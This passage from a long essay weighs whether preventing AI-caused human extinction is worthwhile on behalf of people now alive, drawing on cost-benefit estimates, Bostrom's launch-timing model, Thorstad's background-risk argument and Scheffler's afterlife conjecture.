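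But the critics' own examples of overreach, the Patriot Act and the president's control of nuclear weapons, come from a democracy. A farmer in Kenya has no vote in the countries that build the most powerful AI, though she would die too if it caused human extinction. An assembly that represented everyone at risk would have to include her, and no such parliament exists.

### Who speaks for everyone?

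Most research centres on existential risk are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from very rich people. Cremer and Kemp list $10 million from Elon Musk that launched the Future of Life Institute, and $196 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had granted for work on potential risks from AI by the end of 2021. Crary argues that philanthropy on this scale lets donors shape public life without answering to voters. She adds that the movement doesn't examine where donors' wealth came from, which lets them see themselves as the world's saviours and overlook their part in its injustices.

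A donor's wealth can give outsiders a reason to check the claim that AI might kill people, especially when much of the evidence consists of experts' estimates, but it can't make the claim false or justify ignoring it. The same caution applies to people who profit from building AI and say that it is safe.

Bareis and colleagues tried to check the claim by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Most of the writers were computer scientists and engineers, and almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money or political conditions that an out-of-control AI system would depend on. Some papers attributed consciousness to future machines without good grounds. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" and that policymakers shouldn't give them priority.

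Unlike the objections to Bostrom's definition, this one could undermine the priority of the bare aim. If AI has almost no chance of killing everyone, people should spend their money elsewhere. But a weak set of papers is only modest evidence that the danger is small. The September 2024 search covered two databases of published research, so it left out later work and most of what AI companies report about their own systems. A paper that leaves out electricity supplies can also still be right that a capable system would be hard to control.

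Who speaks for humanity matters most when people disagree about values. An engineer may know better than a nurse how likely an AI system is to escape control, but not whether a 10% chance of everyone dying is acceptable in exchange for faster medical progress. If a few companies take that risk, they impose it on people who never agreed to it. So the critics who object to unaccountable elites also have a reason to oppose reckless AI development, as many people who fear extinction do.

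### Everyone is in danger, but who pays?

The simplest reply to the political critique is that extinction would kill everyone. Bostrom's "humanity" may favour people who dream of living on computers, but an extinction-level plague would kill every Potawatomi person, every landless labourer and every billionaire. Marginalised groups might well die first, since they often have the worst medical care. On this view, concern for these groups would be a strange reason to reject the aim of preventing extinction.

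The critics mostly don't reject concern about human extinction. Cremer and Kemp called the study of potential global catastrophes "vital" in the 2021 version of their argument, and they want to reform the field and open it to more people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which considers the harms of AI in poorer countries, says that existential risks "should not be downplayed entirely", but questions the claim that they matter most. It argues that when rich countries frame AI this way, they encourage investment in the digital economy while people in poorer countries suffer the damage. It cites the misinformation campaigns Kenya has already experienced as an example of what deserves attention.

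The critics can also answer that even if everyone faces the same danger, preventing it can harm some people more than others. The earlier programme, which cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, saves 8,300 living people on average, but only 83 of them are in a country of 83 million. If a rich government pays for the programme by closing clinics in that country that would have saved 1,000 people, the world gains 7,300 lives on average, but the country loses 917. Its citizens could want very much to avoid extinction and still object to funding the programme this way.

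The same goes for emergency powers, which police rarely use equally against all groups, and for the choice of remedy. A long pause in AI development might deprive investors of their profits and some patients of a treatment. A race to build safe AI first might protect the investors but expose everyone to a greater danger. Both policies aim to keep everyone alive, so we can't tell from the aim alone which is fairer.

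One answer is to make the people who create the danger pay to reduce it. AI companies and their investors have the most to gain from taking the risk, so they have the weakest grounds to complain if governments tax them to fund safety research or stop them from building a system. A Kenyan nurse who has had no say in AI development has a strong claim to their protection, and a much weaker duty to leave her patients and work on the problem herself.

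## Are the deaths of people now alive enough?

The Kenyan nurse can object to an AI system killing her without having a theory about humanity's future. The most modest case for preventing extinction relies only on objections like hers. Human extinction from AI would kill more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living.

Almost every view discussed so far, including equivalence and person-affecting views, can accept this because the catastrophe would have billions of victims. Torres also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns on contractualism, which judges acts by rules that no one could reasonably reject. No one could reasonably reject a rule that let humanity die out without harming any living person's interests against her will, but anyone could object to a rule that let a company gamble with her life.

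Torres supports preventing extinction, despite seeing no further loss in a world without people. Torres thinks people underestimate how bad the suffering and early deaths would be, because eight billion deaths don't feel much worse than one billion. One remedy is to break a large number into smaller ones, by thinking of a million deaths as a hundred thousand, then another hundred thousand, and so on. The last people might also suffer in a way that victims of smaller disasters don't, because they couldn't comfort each other by saying that it wasn't the end of the world.

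Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus are an exception. They think death can't harm the person who dies, because she no longer exists. An Epicurean would still oppose a painful plague, but Torres also considers an AI system that kills everyone instantly, without warning or pain. The Epicurean couldn't say this was bad for the victims. He would even seem to have to say that one child's death from malaria is worse, because the child's parents would be alive to grieve.

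Most people would take this as a reason to reject Epicurus's view, which also implies that shooting a hermit in his sleep does him no harm. The usual alternative is that death harms a person by taking away the life she would otherwise have had. On this account, killing everyone would be terrible however quickly it happened. But the harm also depends on how much life each person would have had, and AI might change that too.

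### What is a small cut in risk worth?

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on slightly reducing people's risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people spend on bike helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

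This method doesn't need an objective good, because it starts from what people will give up to stay alive. But it includes a limited kind of impartiality, since a government usually applies the same figure to all its citizens.

For 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth

340,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion, or $10 per American. Neither figure includes people not yet born.

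The $3.4 trillion figure is less reliable than the smaller one. It comes to $10,000 per American, and someone who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk might not have $10,000 to avoid a risk a thousand times larger. But even a tenth of it, $340 billion, would pay for a lot of prevention.

### The case for more government spending

Shulman and Thornley use this method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they take Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which together give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. They conclude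 that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then list measures the government could take, such as developing vaccines for the most threatening families of virus, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect these measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

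1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion.

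The package therefore passes the test on fairly cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate. Americans already alive would get about 80% of the extra years of life, a share worth $517 billion, so the package passes even if no one else counts. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

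Their weakest assumption is how much the package would reduce the risk. To defend it, they imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. That is a larger reduction than it sounds, about 5% of all the risk they estimate, and they say they don't have the space to defend it fully.

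The result also supports few conclusions about AI on its own. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They think the pandemic measures would be worth paying for even if they only made another pandemic like Covid less likely. A reader who thinks AI risk is science fiction could accept their argument and leave out the AI spending.

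But the AI budget is also easily worthwhile on its own. Without discounting, spending $10 billion is worthwhile for Americans if it cuts the risk of extinction by about three in a million. Discounting at 7% for ten years raises the required reduction to about six in a million. To reject the spending on these grounds, someone would have to be very confident that the danger is tiny or that the research won't help.

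The argument counts only living people, so it is about mass death more than extinction. By that count, a disaster that killed five billion of the 8.3 billion people now alive would be about 60% as bad as one that killed everyone. Shulman and Thornley recognise this when they discuss refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Because refuges would do little for most people alive today, they think the government should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay to protect humanity's long-term future.

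Shulman and Thornley see this modesty as an advantage. A government that acted on the standard case might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would remove it. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their claim is plausible while cheap, useful measures still lack funding, but less so once governments have funded them.

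### How much of the economy?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks a similar question about AI alone. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones observes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as that. According to Gilson (2026), he is considering the dangers that someone might use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or that AI might itself wipe people out, perhaps without malice.

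If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, a country could justify spending about 5% of its output each year to prevent it, provided the spending worked. Jones's fuller model allows for less effective spending, and in most of the cases he considers, it still justifies spending at least 1% of output a year, without giving any weight to future generations.

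The optimal amount of spending depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, Klement reports that the optimal spending in Jones's model is 8.3% of output if the risk is half as large as in Jones's main case. It is 5.9% if the risk is as large as in the main case but spending removes only a fifth of it instead of half. Giving weight to children and grandchildren raises the figure to 29.5%.

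One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's list includes at most $10 billion of AI work over a decade, or $1 billion a year. The figures differ so much partly because Jones asks how much a country should be willing to pay for an effective remedy, while Shulman and Thornley price particular proposals. A man with a deadly disease might pay $100,000 for a cure, but if the only known treatment costs $300, he can't use the rest to buy more health. If governments suddenly offered $300 billion a year for AI safety, they might struggle to find enough good researchers.

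### Worth paying for, but does it come first?

A programme can be worth far more than it costs and still be a lower priority than another. Suppose a charity can save a life from malaria for $5,000. (This figure is illustrative, and the results scale with it.) For $41.5 million, the charity could save 8,300 lives, the same number expected from the earlier programme that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. By the American calculation, that cut is worth $3.4 billion. If the programme costs $1 billion, the US government can justify it to its citizens, but a donor who counts everyone's life equally should give to the malaria charity instead.

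The gap arises because rich people can pay a lot to avoid small risks, while the charity works where saving a life is cheap. The table shows what $10 billion spent on AI safety would achieve, without discounting, if it cut extinction risk by different amounts.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Living people saved, on average | Cost per life | Worth it for Americans at $10 million a life? | Better than a charity at $5,000 a life? |
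|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 83 million | $120 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | $1,200 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 percentage points | 830,000 | $12,000 | Yes | No |
| One in a million | 8,300 | $1.2 million | No | No |

To match the charity, the spending has to cut the risk by about 0.024 percentage points, or about one chance in 4,000. How hard that is depends on how large the risk is. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this decade, the spending has to remove only about 1/400 of the risk. If the chance is 0.1%, it has to remove about a quarter, and if the chance is 0.01%, even removing all of it wouldn't be enough.

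Shulman and Thornley's full package does worse on the same test. If spending $400 billion cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and five billion people would die in that catastrophe, the package costs $80,000 per life saved. With their best guess of 0.5 points, it costs $16,000. Both figures are cheap compared with what the US government pays to save lives through road safety and pollution rules, but not compared with the charity.

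Whether prevention comes first depends partly on who is spending the money and what else they could do with it. A transport department that usually pays $10 million to save an American life could do far better by funding useful AI safety work. A donor who can send money anywhere needs much better evidence that the work is effective. A parochialist would count fewer people on both sides of the comparison.

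The charity also has some advantages that the table leaves out. Malaria kills many young children, who may lose 60 years of life or more, whereas the average person now alive has about 40 years left. Researchers can also test whether nets work by comparing villages that have them with villages that don't, but no such comparison is possible for preventing human extinction. In favor of AI safety, the first $10 billion spent on a neglected problem will probably do more good than the next $10 billion. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that few people are working on it could reasonably put AI first, purely for the sake of people now alive.

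### What if AI could also save people?

The calculations so far include the people AI might kill but not the people it might save. If death is bad because it deprives people of life, then a cancer death that AI could have prevented also matters.

Jones asked in an earlier paper how much existential risk it would be worth accepting for unusually fast economic growth, as Houlden (2024) explains in *The AI Dilemma*. The answer depends on how much people gain from getting richer when they are already rich. Suppose a person spends $50,000 a year and each year of her life is worth five times that, or roughly $10 million over 40 years. AI would multiply her spending by ten, but with a one-off risk of killing her. If each doubling of her spending makes her life better by the same amount, she should accept a risk of up to about 32%. If each doubling helps only half as much as the previous one, she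 should accept no more than about 15%, and even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 17%.

Longer lives can justify taking much more risk than higher incomes can. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the risk worth taking in Jones's model rises greatly if AI can lower death rates as well as raise incomes. His own paper explores this possibility by asking when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count.

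He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

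which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is dangerous too. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play that game isn't already dying.

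But a patient can also wait for a safer operation. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model that allows a choice of dates, the risk falls by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances. Here are some of the best delays he calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
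| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would otherwise have lived to benefit from a successful launch, so waiting also deprives about 2% of people of that benefit. The best delay is therefore only eight months.

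The 2.5% seems much too high. Bostrom gets it by turning 40 years of remaining life into a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Most people are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. Using 0.75% in his formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less if we account for aging. His more complicated models start from the same 2.5%, so their short delays need similar caution.

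### Would people take the bet?

Bostrom's first calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40 years. He points out that most people wouldn't toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He therefore tries a version where extra years matter less to people who already have many. This makes the best delays longer in many cases, though usually not by much.

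The value of a statistical life is based on what people would choose, but the 97% limit is based on adding up years. Probably very few people would accept a 97% chance of dying this year for a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, although this gives them slightly more life on average. If there is no universal good that obliges people to maximise their expected years, they aren't mistaken to refuse. A company that launches superintelligence also imposes the risk on everyone, unlike a surgeon whose patient can refuse the operation.

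People would also want different launch dates. An 85-year-old has little time to wait for a cure, while her granddaughter can wait decades for a safer launch. Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner. The grandmother might still prefer a delay for her granddaughter's sake, but Bostrom replies that young people love their grandparents too, so these concerns may roughly cancel out.

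Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would recommend much longer delays. Bostrom suspects that people hold this opinion because they see how frail and lonely old people often are, and superintelligence might change that. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

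### Spending and waiting

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He recommends moving quickly to build a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then perhaps pausing before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can test the actual system. In one of his scenarios, such a system would normally take five years to build and would start with a 20% risk of killing everyone. If people could choose the timing freely, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years before launch.

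He says this isn't a policy recommendation, because the models leave out a lot and attempts to pause could backfire. For example, a badly designed ban might move development to secret military projects or become permanent. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, he adds that he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people all things considered, and sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

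Giving up the standard case does make delay harder to justify. Delaying superintelligence by a year means about 62 million more deaths if it would have prevented every death in that year. If only people now alive count, the delay must cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If 10¹⁶ possible lives count too, a cut of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes a similar point about self-interest. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he thinks selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

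But this objection to waiting doesn't apply to safety research that can go on while developers build the system. A cancer patient who hopes AI will cure her has a strong reason to want it not to kill her first. The case for waiting is also stronger if she can get the cure another way. Bostrom says a breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence could push the best launch date back considerably, and Houlden finds that people should accept less risk if the economy can grow without advanced AI or if they can pause to make it safer. People who care only about those now alive could therefore support AI that designs drugs while opposing a rush to build much more powerful AI.

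### What if humanity is likely to die out anyway?

Some people who think AI is very dangerous also expect other dangers to follow. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that this greatly weakens the standard case. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life, and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. If both stay the same, the future has an expected value of

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

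The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risks. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, because it includes this century as well as the future beyond it, so the reduction is worth

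*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. The art lover's calculation was an example of the same result, since removing a tenth of this year's risk always gained a tenth of a year.

Thorstad considers several ways to restore the enormous values in the standard case. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half of the present century. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth about five ninths of a century. The most promising answer is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing, but Thorstad thinks there isn't good enough evidence for this. Bostrom suggests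 that superintelligence could protect people from war and engineered diseases, but then the far future depends on making superintelligence safe enough to provide that protection.

This problem barely weakens the case based on people now alive. If the background risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries, rather than the ten million assumed in Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, so the expected number of lives falls by a factor of 2.5 million. But people with about 40 years left face that risk only for those 40 years. It gives them about a 9% chance of dying in some other catastrophe, so saving them from AI is worth at most about 9% less.

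A high estimate of the risk from AI itself has the opposite effect, because there is more risk to remove. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this decade, removing a hundredth of that risk saves 8.3 million living people on average, however long humanity lasts afterwards. If the chance is 0.1%, removing a hundredth of it saves 83,000.

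## Do people's own attachments depend on later generations?

The case based on living people gives no reason to prevent an extinction that would happen after they have all died. Suppose the woman of 85 learns that AI won't endanger anyone for another 150 years. A calculation that counts only living people then gives her no reason to spend anything on preventing the catastrophe. But she might still mind about it. Perhaps she has spent forty years building up a choir, and feels that this was worth doing partly because other people would go on singing.

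If so, her own life gives her a reason to prevent extinction, even if she doesn't think that the unborn have a claim to exist or that the world is better the more happy people it contains.

### The asteroid and the infertile world

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks people to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most would feel "profound dismay". He expects few to be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to see it, or to weigh the end of love and joy against the end of torture and injustice to decide whether the news was good. He infers that people care about more than their own experiences, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

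The news would also change what people did. A cancer researcher would have little reason to carry on, since a cure is probably decades away and even one discovered tomorrow would help patients only briefly. Yet she works cheerfully today, knowing that she may well die before anyone finds a cure, so the death of everyone else would undermine her project in a way that her own death doesn't.

The asteroid also kills people's children and friends, which would be reason enough for dismay. To remove that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live a full life. James imagines apathy and despair spreading even to music, food and sex, and he finds this roughly believable. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.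 (By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death.)

Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and no government treats this as an emergency. The infertile world differs only in that no new people are born. If that difference would be a catastrophe for us, then in one respect the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. Scheffler means that people rely more on the existence of those strangers than on their own survival to find their lives worthwhile. He doesn't claim that people usually do more to ensure that later generations exist than to stay alive themselves.

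Some of the despair might come from the fear of growing old with nobody to look after you. He replies that people would be appalled even if robots could provide all the care they needed. The despair might also come from disappointed expectations, but he doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel much better. Both replies rest on his own sense of how people would react.

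The economist Partha Dasgupta makes a similar argument about families in a book excerpt that Literary Hub published in 2026. Most people will never produce a great painting or a scientific discovery, but they teach their children family stories and rituals that they hope will last. Dasgupta thinks posterity can do something for us too, contrary to what people often think, because descendants give our lives a value that death would otherwise take away.

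All this is compatible with an equivalence view of extinction. Someone can think an empty world is no loss in itself and still think peaceful extinction would be bad for the last people if it left them with less to live for.

### A prediction or a reason?

The London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* describes Scheffler's claim as a prediction about how people would react, and nobody has been able to test it. Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who commented on the lectures, expected people to keep caring about whatever they valued for its own sake. Gray's *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* (2017) likewise argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. Scheffler himself accepts that people in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and probably friends too.

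If the claim were only a prediction that people would despair, it would be a weak reason to prevent some kinds of extinction, because an AI system that killed everyone without warning would give nobody time to despair. And if despair were the only problem in the infertile world, a government could solve it by lying about the birth rate.

Scheffler considers a drug that would make people in a doomed world believe that humanity was going to survive. He thinks they would see the drug as a much worse remedy than actual survival, because it would only make their activities *seem* worthwhile. So people seem to believe that the value of what they do depends on later generations actually existing. Scheffler admits that this belief might be false. The conjecture is direct evidence only about people's attitudes.

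The belief is clearly true of some activities. A cancer researcher who gives up in the doomed world makes no mistake, since her work was for patients who will never exist. Scheffler is less sure about a historian who loses interest in Bulgarian military history. Someone who stops enjoying his dinner because there will be no people in 2150 seems more like a person with depression than someone who has correctly noticed that dinner is no longer worth enjoying. Later generations therefore matter most to activities that aim at something beyond the person's own lifetime.

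### Someone who would not mind

Scheffler says that by "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that is. Some people who say they don't share them may be mistaken about themselves. For example, a man who says he doesn't care what happens after his death, but who spends his weekends planting oaks rather than faster-growing trees, may care more than he realizes.

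Scheffler has no argument that someone ought to mind human extinction if he lives for surfing and his friends and hopes for nothing that would outlast them. People who expect to go to heaven may also need later generations less, and Scheffler worries that their belief could make them too willing to accept the end of life on Earth.

People's attachments can also give them reason to support other causes. A Welsh speaker may hope that her great-grandchildren will sing in Welsh. Human extinction would prevent that, but so would everyone switching to English. If she thinks the second is much more likely, her attachment gives her more reason to fund a Welsh school than AI safety.

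### How many generations?

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler takes it as given that such distant endings don't trouble most people. To stay untroubled, they need humanity to last long after they die, but not forever. He isn't sure they have a reason to treat near and distant endings differently, and suspects they just can't fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.

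So the far future counts for much less under these attachments than in the standard case. The effect is similar to that in the example of the art lover, who cares 1% less about each year than the last. If a woman cares half as much about each generation as about the one before it, all the generations after her own together matter to her at most twice as much as her children's generation alone, however long humanity lasts.

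Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that the timing of extinction doesn't matter at all from an impersonal point of view. Humanity will die out eventually, so some generation has to be the last. If extinction comes in the year 3000 instead of 2100, the people of 2100 are spared this but the people of 3000 are not. An observer who cared equally about everyone, and saw no gain in adding more people, would have little reason to prefer either date. (On the Total View she would prefer the later date, because more people would have lived.)

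People who live at a particular time can have reasons to want extinction to come later. A couple in 2026, for example, can hope that their grandchildren's generation won't be the last. Lenman calls such reasons "generation-centred" and thinks they are good ones, though other considerations can outweigh them. For example, wanting successors doesn't justify having children who are likely to suffer terribly. Each generation has such reasons, so people might always have a reason to postpone extinction, even though nobody today has a reason to care much about the year 1,000,000.

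### Unfinished work and old debts

Some collective projects take longer than a few generations. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped with some of its long undertakings incomplete. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this thought using the example of science, whose goal is to understand nature systematically. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the team's victory even though they died long before the finish.

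Knutzen distinguishes between the value of keeping something going and the value of making progress towards a goal. He thinks Scheffler appeals mainly to the first, since people who want what they love to last might be content if culture never changed again. Art can also be worth continuing, but it has no obvious final goal. Science does have one, which humanity would never reach if it died out now.

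An unfinished task is a reason to keep humanity going only if completing it requires people. An empty world would have no hunger or war, but someone has to be around to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. If scientists completed such a project in 2200, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, it would no longer count against extinction. Knutzen accepts this, because he thinks unfinished business is only one of several things that make extinction bad.

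He also thinks progress in science would be valuable whether or not any particular person cared about it. Someone who no longer believes in impartial goods can't accept this, but she can agree with Bennett, who treated his own position as a personal preference. For example, a physicist who has spent her life on one small part of a problem may want very much for someone to solve the rest.

In a 2020 paper, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued that letting humanity die out would wrong earlier people who made grave sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. Someone with a person-affecting view could accept this more easily than a duty to the unborn, since the people wronged did exist.

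But it is hard to say how much future these debts require. A soldier who died liberating France in 1944 has already benefited millions of people, and extinction in 2100 wouldn't undo that. Probably few people have made sacrifices for anyone living ten thousand years later. The dead also hoped for many things that we don't feel bound to provide, such as the victory of their religion. If there is a debt, it seems to count most against gambling away what earlier generations left us. It gives a nurse less reason to give up her income to protect that inheritance.

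### Is humanity valuable for its own sake?

In 2017 the philosopher Johann Frick argued that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a culture might be. He had in mind human capacities such as language, moral understanding, science and a sense of history. He thought the right response to this value was to ensure that humanity survives and flourishes, which doesn't require creating as many people as possible. He can therefore hold a further-loss view without accepting the repugnant conclusion.

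But it also brings back an objective good. If humanity is valuable in itself and preserving it is the right response, a person who doesn't care whether it survives is missing something, whatever her own attachments are. Her reason to preserve it is also impartial, because it doesn't depend on who she is. An anti-realist can keep part of the idea by treasuring humanity for its own sake, as people love their home town without thinking strangers must love it too. Humanity's final value is then one more attachment, so it gives the surfer no reason to change his mind.

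People who treasure humanity may disagree about what they value. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, points out that we can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. If Frick values individual humans, respecting their value doesn't commit us to creating more of them, and humanity could still die out. If he values something over and above the individuals, he has to say what it is. The forest comparison suggests a partial answer, since a forester can replace dying trees without wanting as many trees as possible, but it leaves open how many people it takes to make up humanity.

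Finneron-Burns uses four cases to test what "humanity" means. In the first, a disaster leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely feed themselves. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives in misery under a totalitarian world government. In the fourth, machines that think, feel and do science have replaced all humans. The species survives in the first three cases, but she thinks humanity has ended in all four. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, because she thinks this is what people care about.

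To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams. It can matter to us whether humans or machines write the symphonies, because humans are our own kind, though it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. This argument appeals to attachment and doesn't depend on an objective good. But attachment also gives little support to bare survival, since a few thousand prisoners in cells would preserve very little of what the choir's founder wanted to last.

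Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to adding any special value of humanity to the wellbeing of future people. Suppose 1,000 people will live after us, half with lives just worth living (+1 each) and half with lives just not worth living (−1 each). The total is zero, so if humanity has any special value, survival is better than extinction. If the good lives then become bad one at a time, the total falls by two at each step. Fanciullo expects defenders of the special value to prefer extinction by the time all 1,000 lives are bad.

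They must say at which step survival stops being better than extinction. If it's the first, humanity's special value was worth no more than a tiny difference to one person's life. If it's the hundredth, they must explain why it wasn't the ninetieth. They could say that over some range neither outcome is better and the two aren't exactly equal either, as we might say of Einstein's and Bach's genius, but then they must explain where that range ends. On the view that only wellbeing counts, survival is better than extinction whenever total wellbeing is above zero.

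Fanciullo admits that this doesn't prove humanity has no special value. That value may have a definite weight that we don't know how to find. People also often weigh things without a formula. Nobody can say exactly how many cancelled dinners would make a friendship not worth keeping, but friendships still have value. The rival view also has awkward results. In an abstract on the Queen's University website, the philosopher Owen Clifton notes that a dystopia could contain more happiness overall than a utopia, for instance if it were much larger, although losing the utopia seems far worse.

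Fanciullo's objection is more serious for claims about priority. A donor who accepts that humanity has final value still needs to know how much malaria prevention to give up for it, and she can't work that out from Frick's argument. Fanciullo sets attachments aside, and his objection applies less to them because their weight depends on how much the person cares. But the amount to give up will then differ from one donor to the next.

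### What an attachment is worth

Suppose that living in an infertile world would take away a fifth of what makes life worthwhile for the average person. This fraction is a guess, and the results scale with it. Across 8.3 billion people, that is as bad as losing about 1.7 billion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction through infertility by one in a million is then worth about 1,700 lives, compared with 8,300 if the extinction kills everyone. A donor who could save a life from malaria for $5,000 should pay up to about $8.3 million for that cut in the infertility risk.

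If AI might kill everyone within ten years, people's attachments to things that depend on later generations add little to the expected loss, because the deaths account for most of it. These attachments matter more for dangers that would arrive after everyone now alive has died.

These attachments are also a better argument for public spending than for private donations. If humanity survives, the choir's founder gets what she wanted whether or not she contributed, so she may be tempted to leave the cost to others. Dasgupta sees a similar problem with raising children. An artist may count on future audiences without having children himself, but there will be no audiences if everyone does the same. Taxes can solve this problem for extinction risk, because people who would give very little on their own might vote for a programme that everyone pays for.

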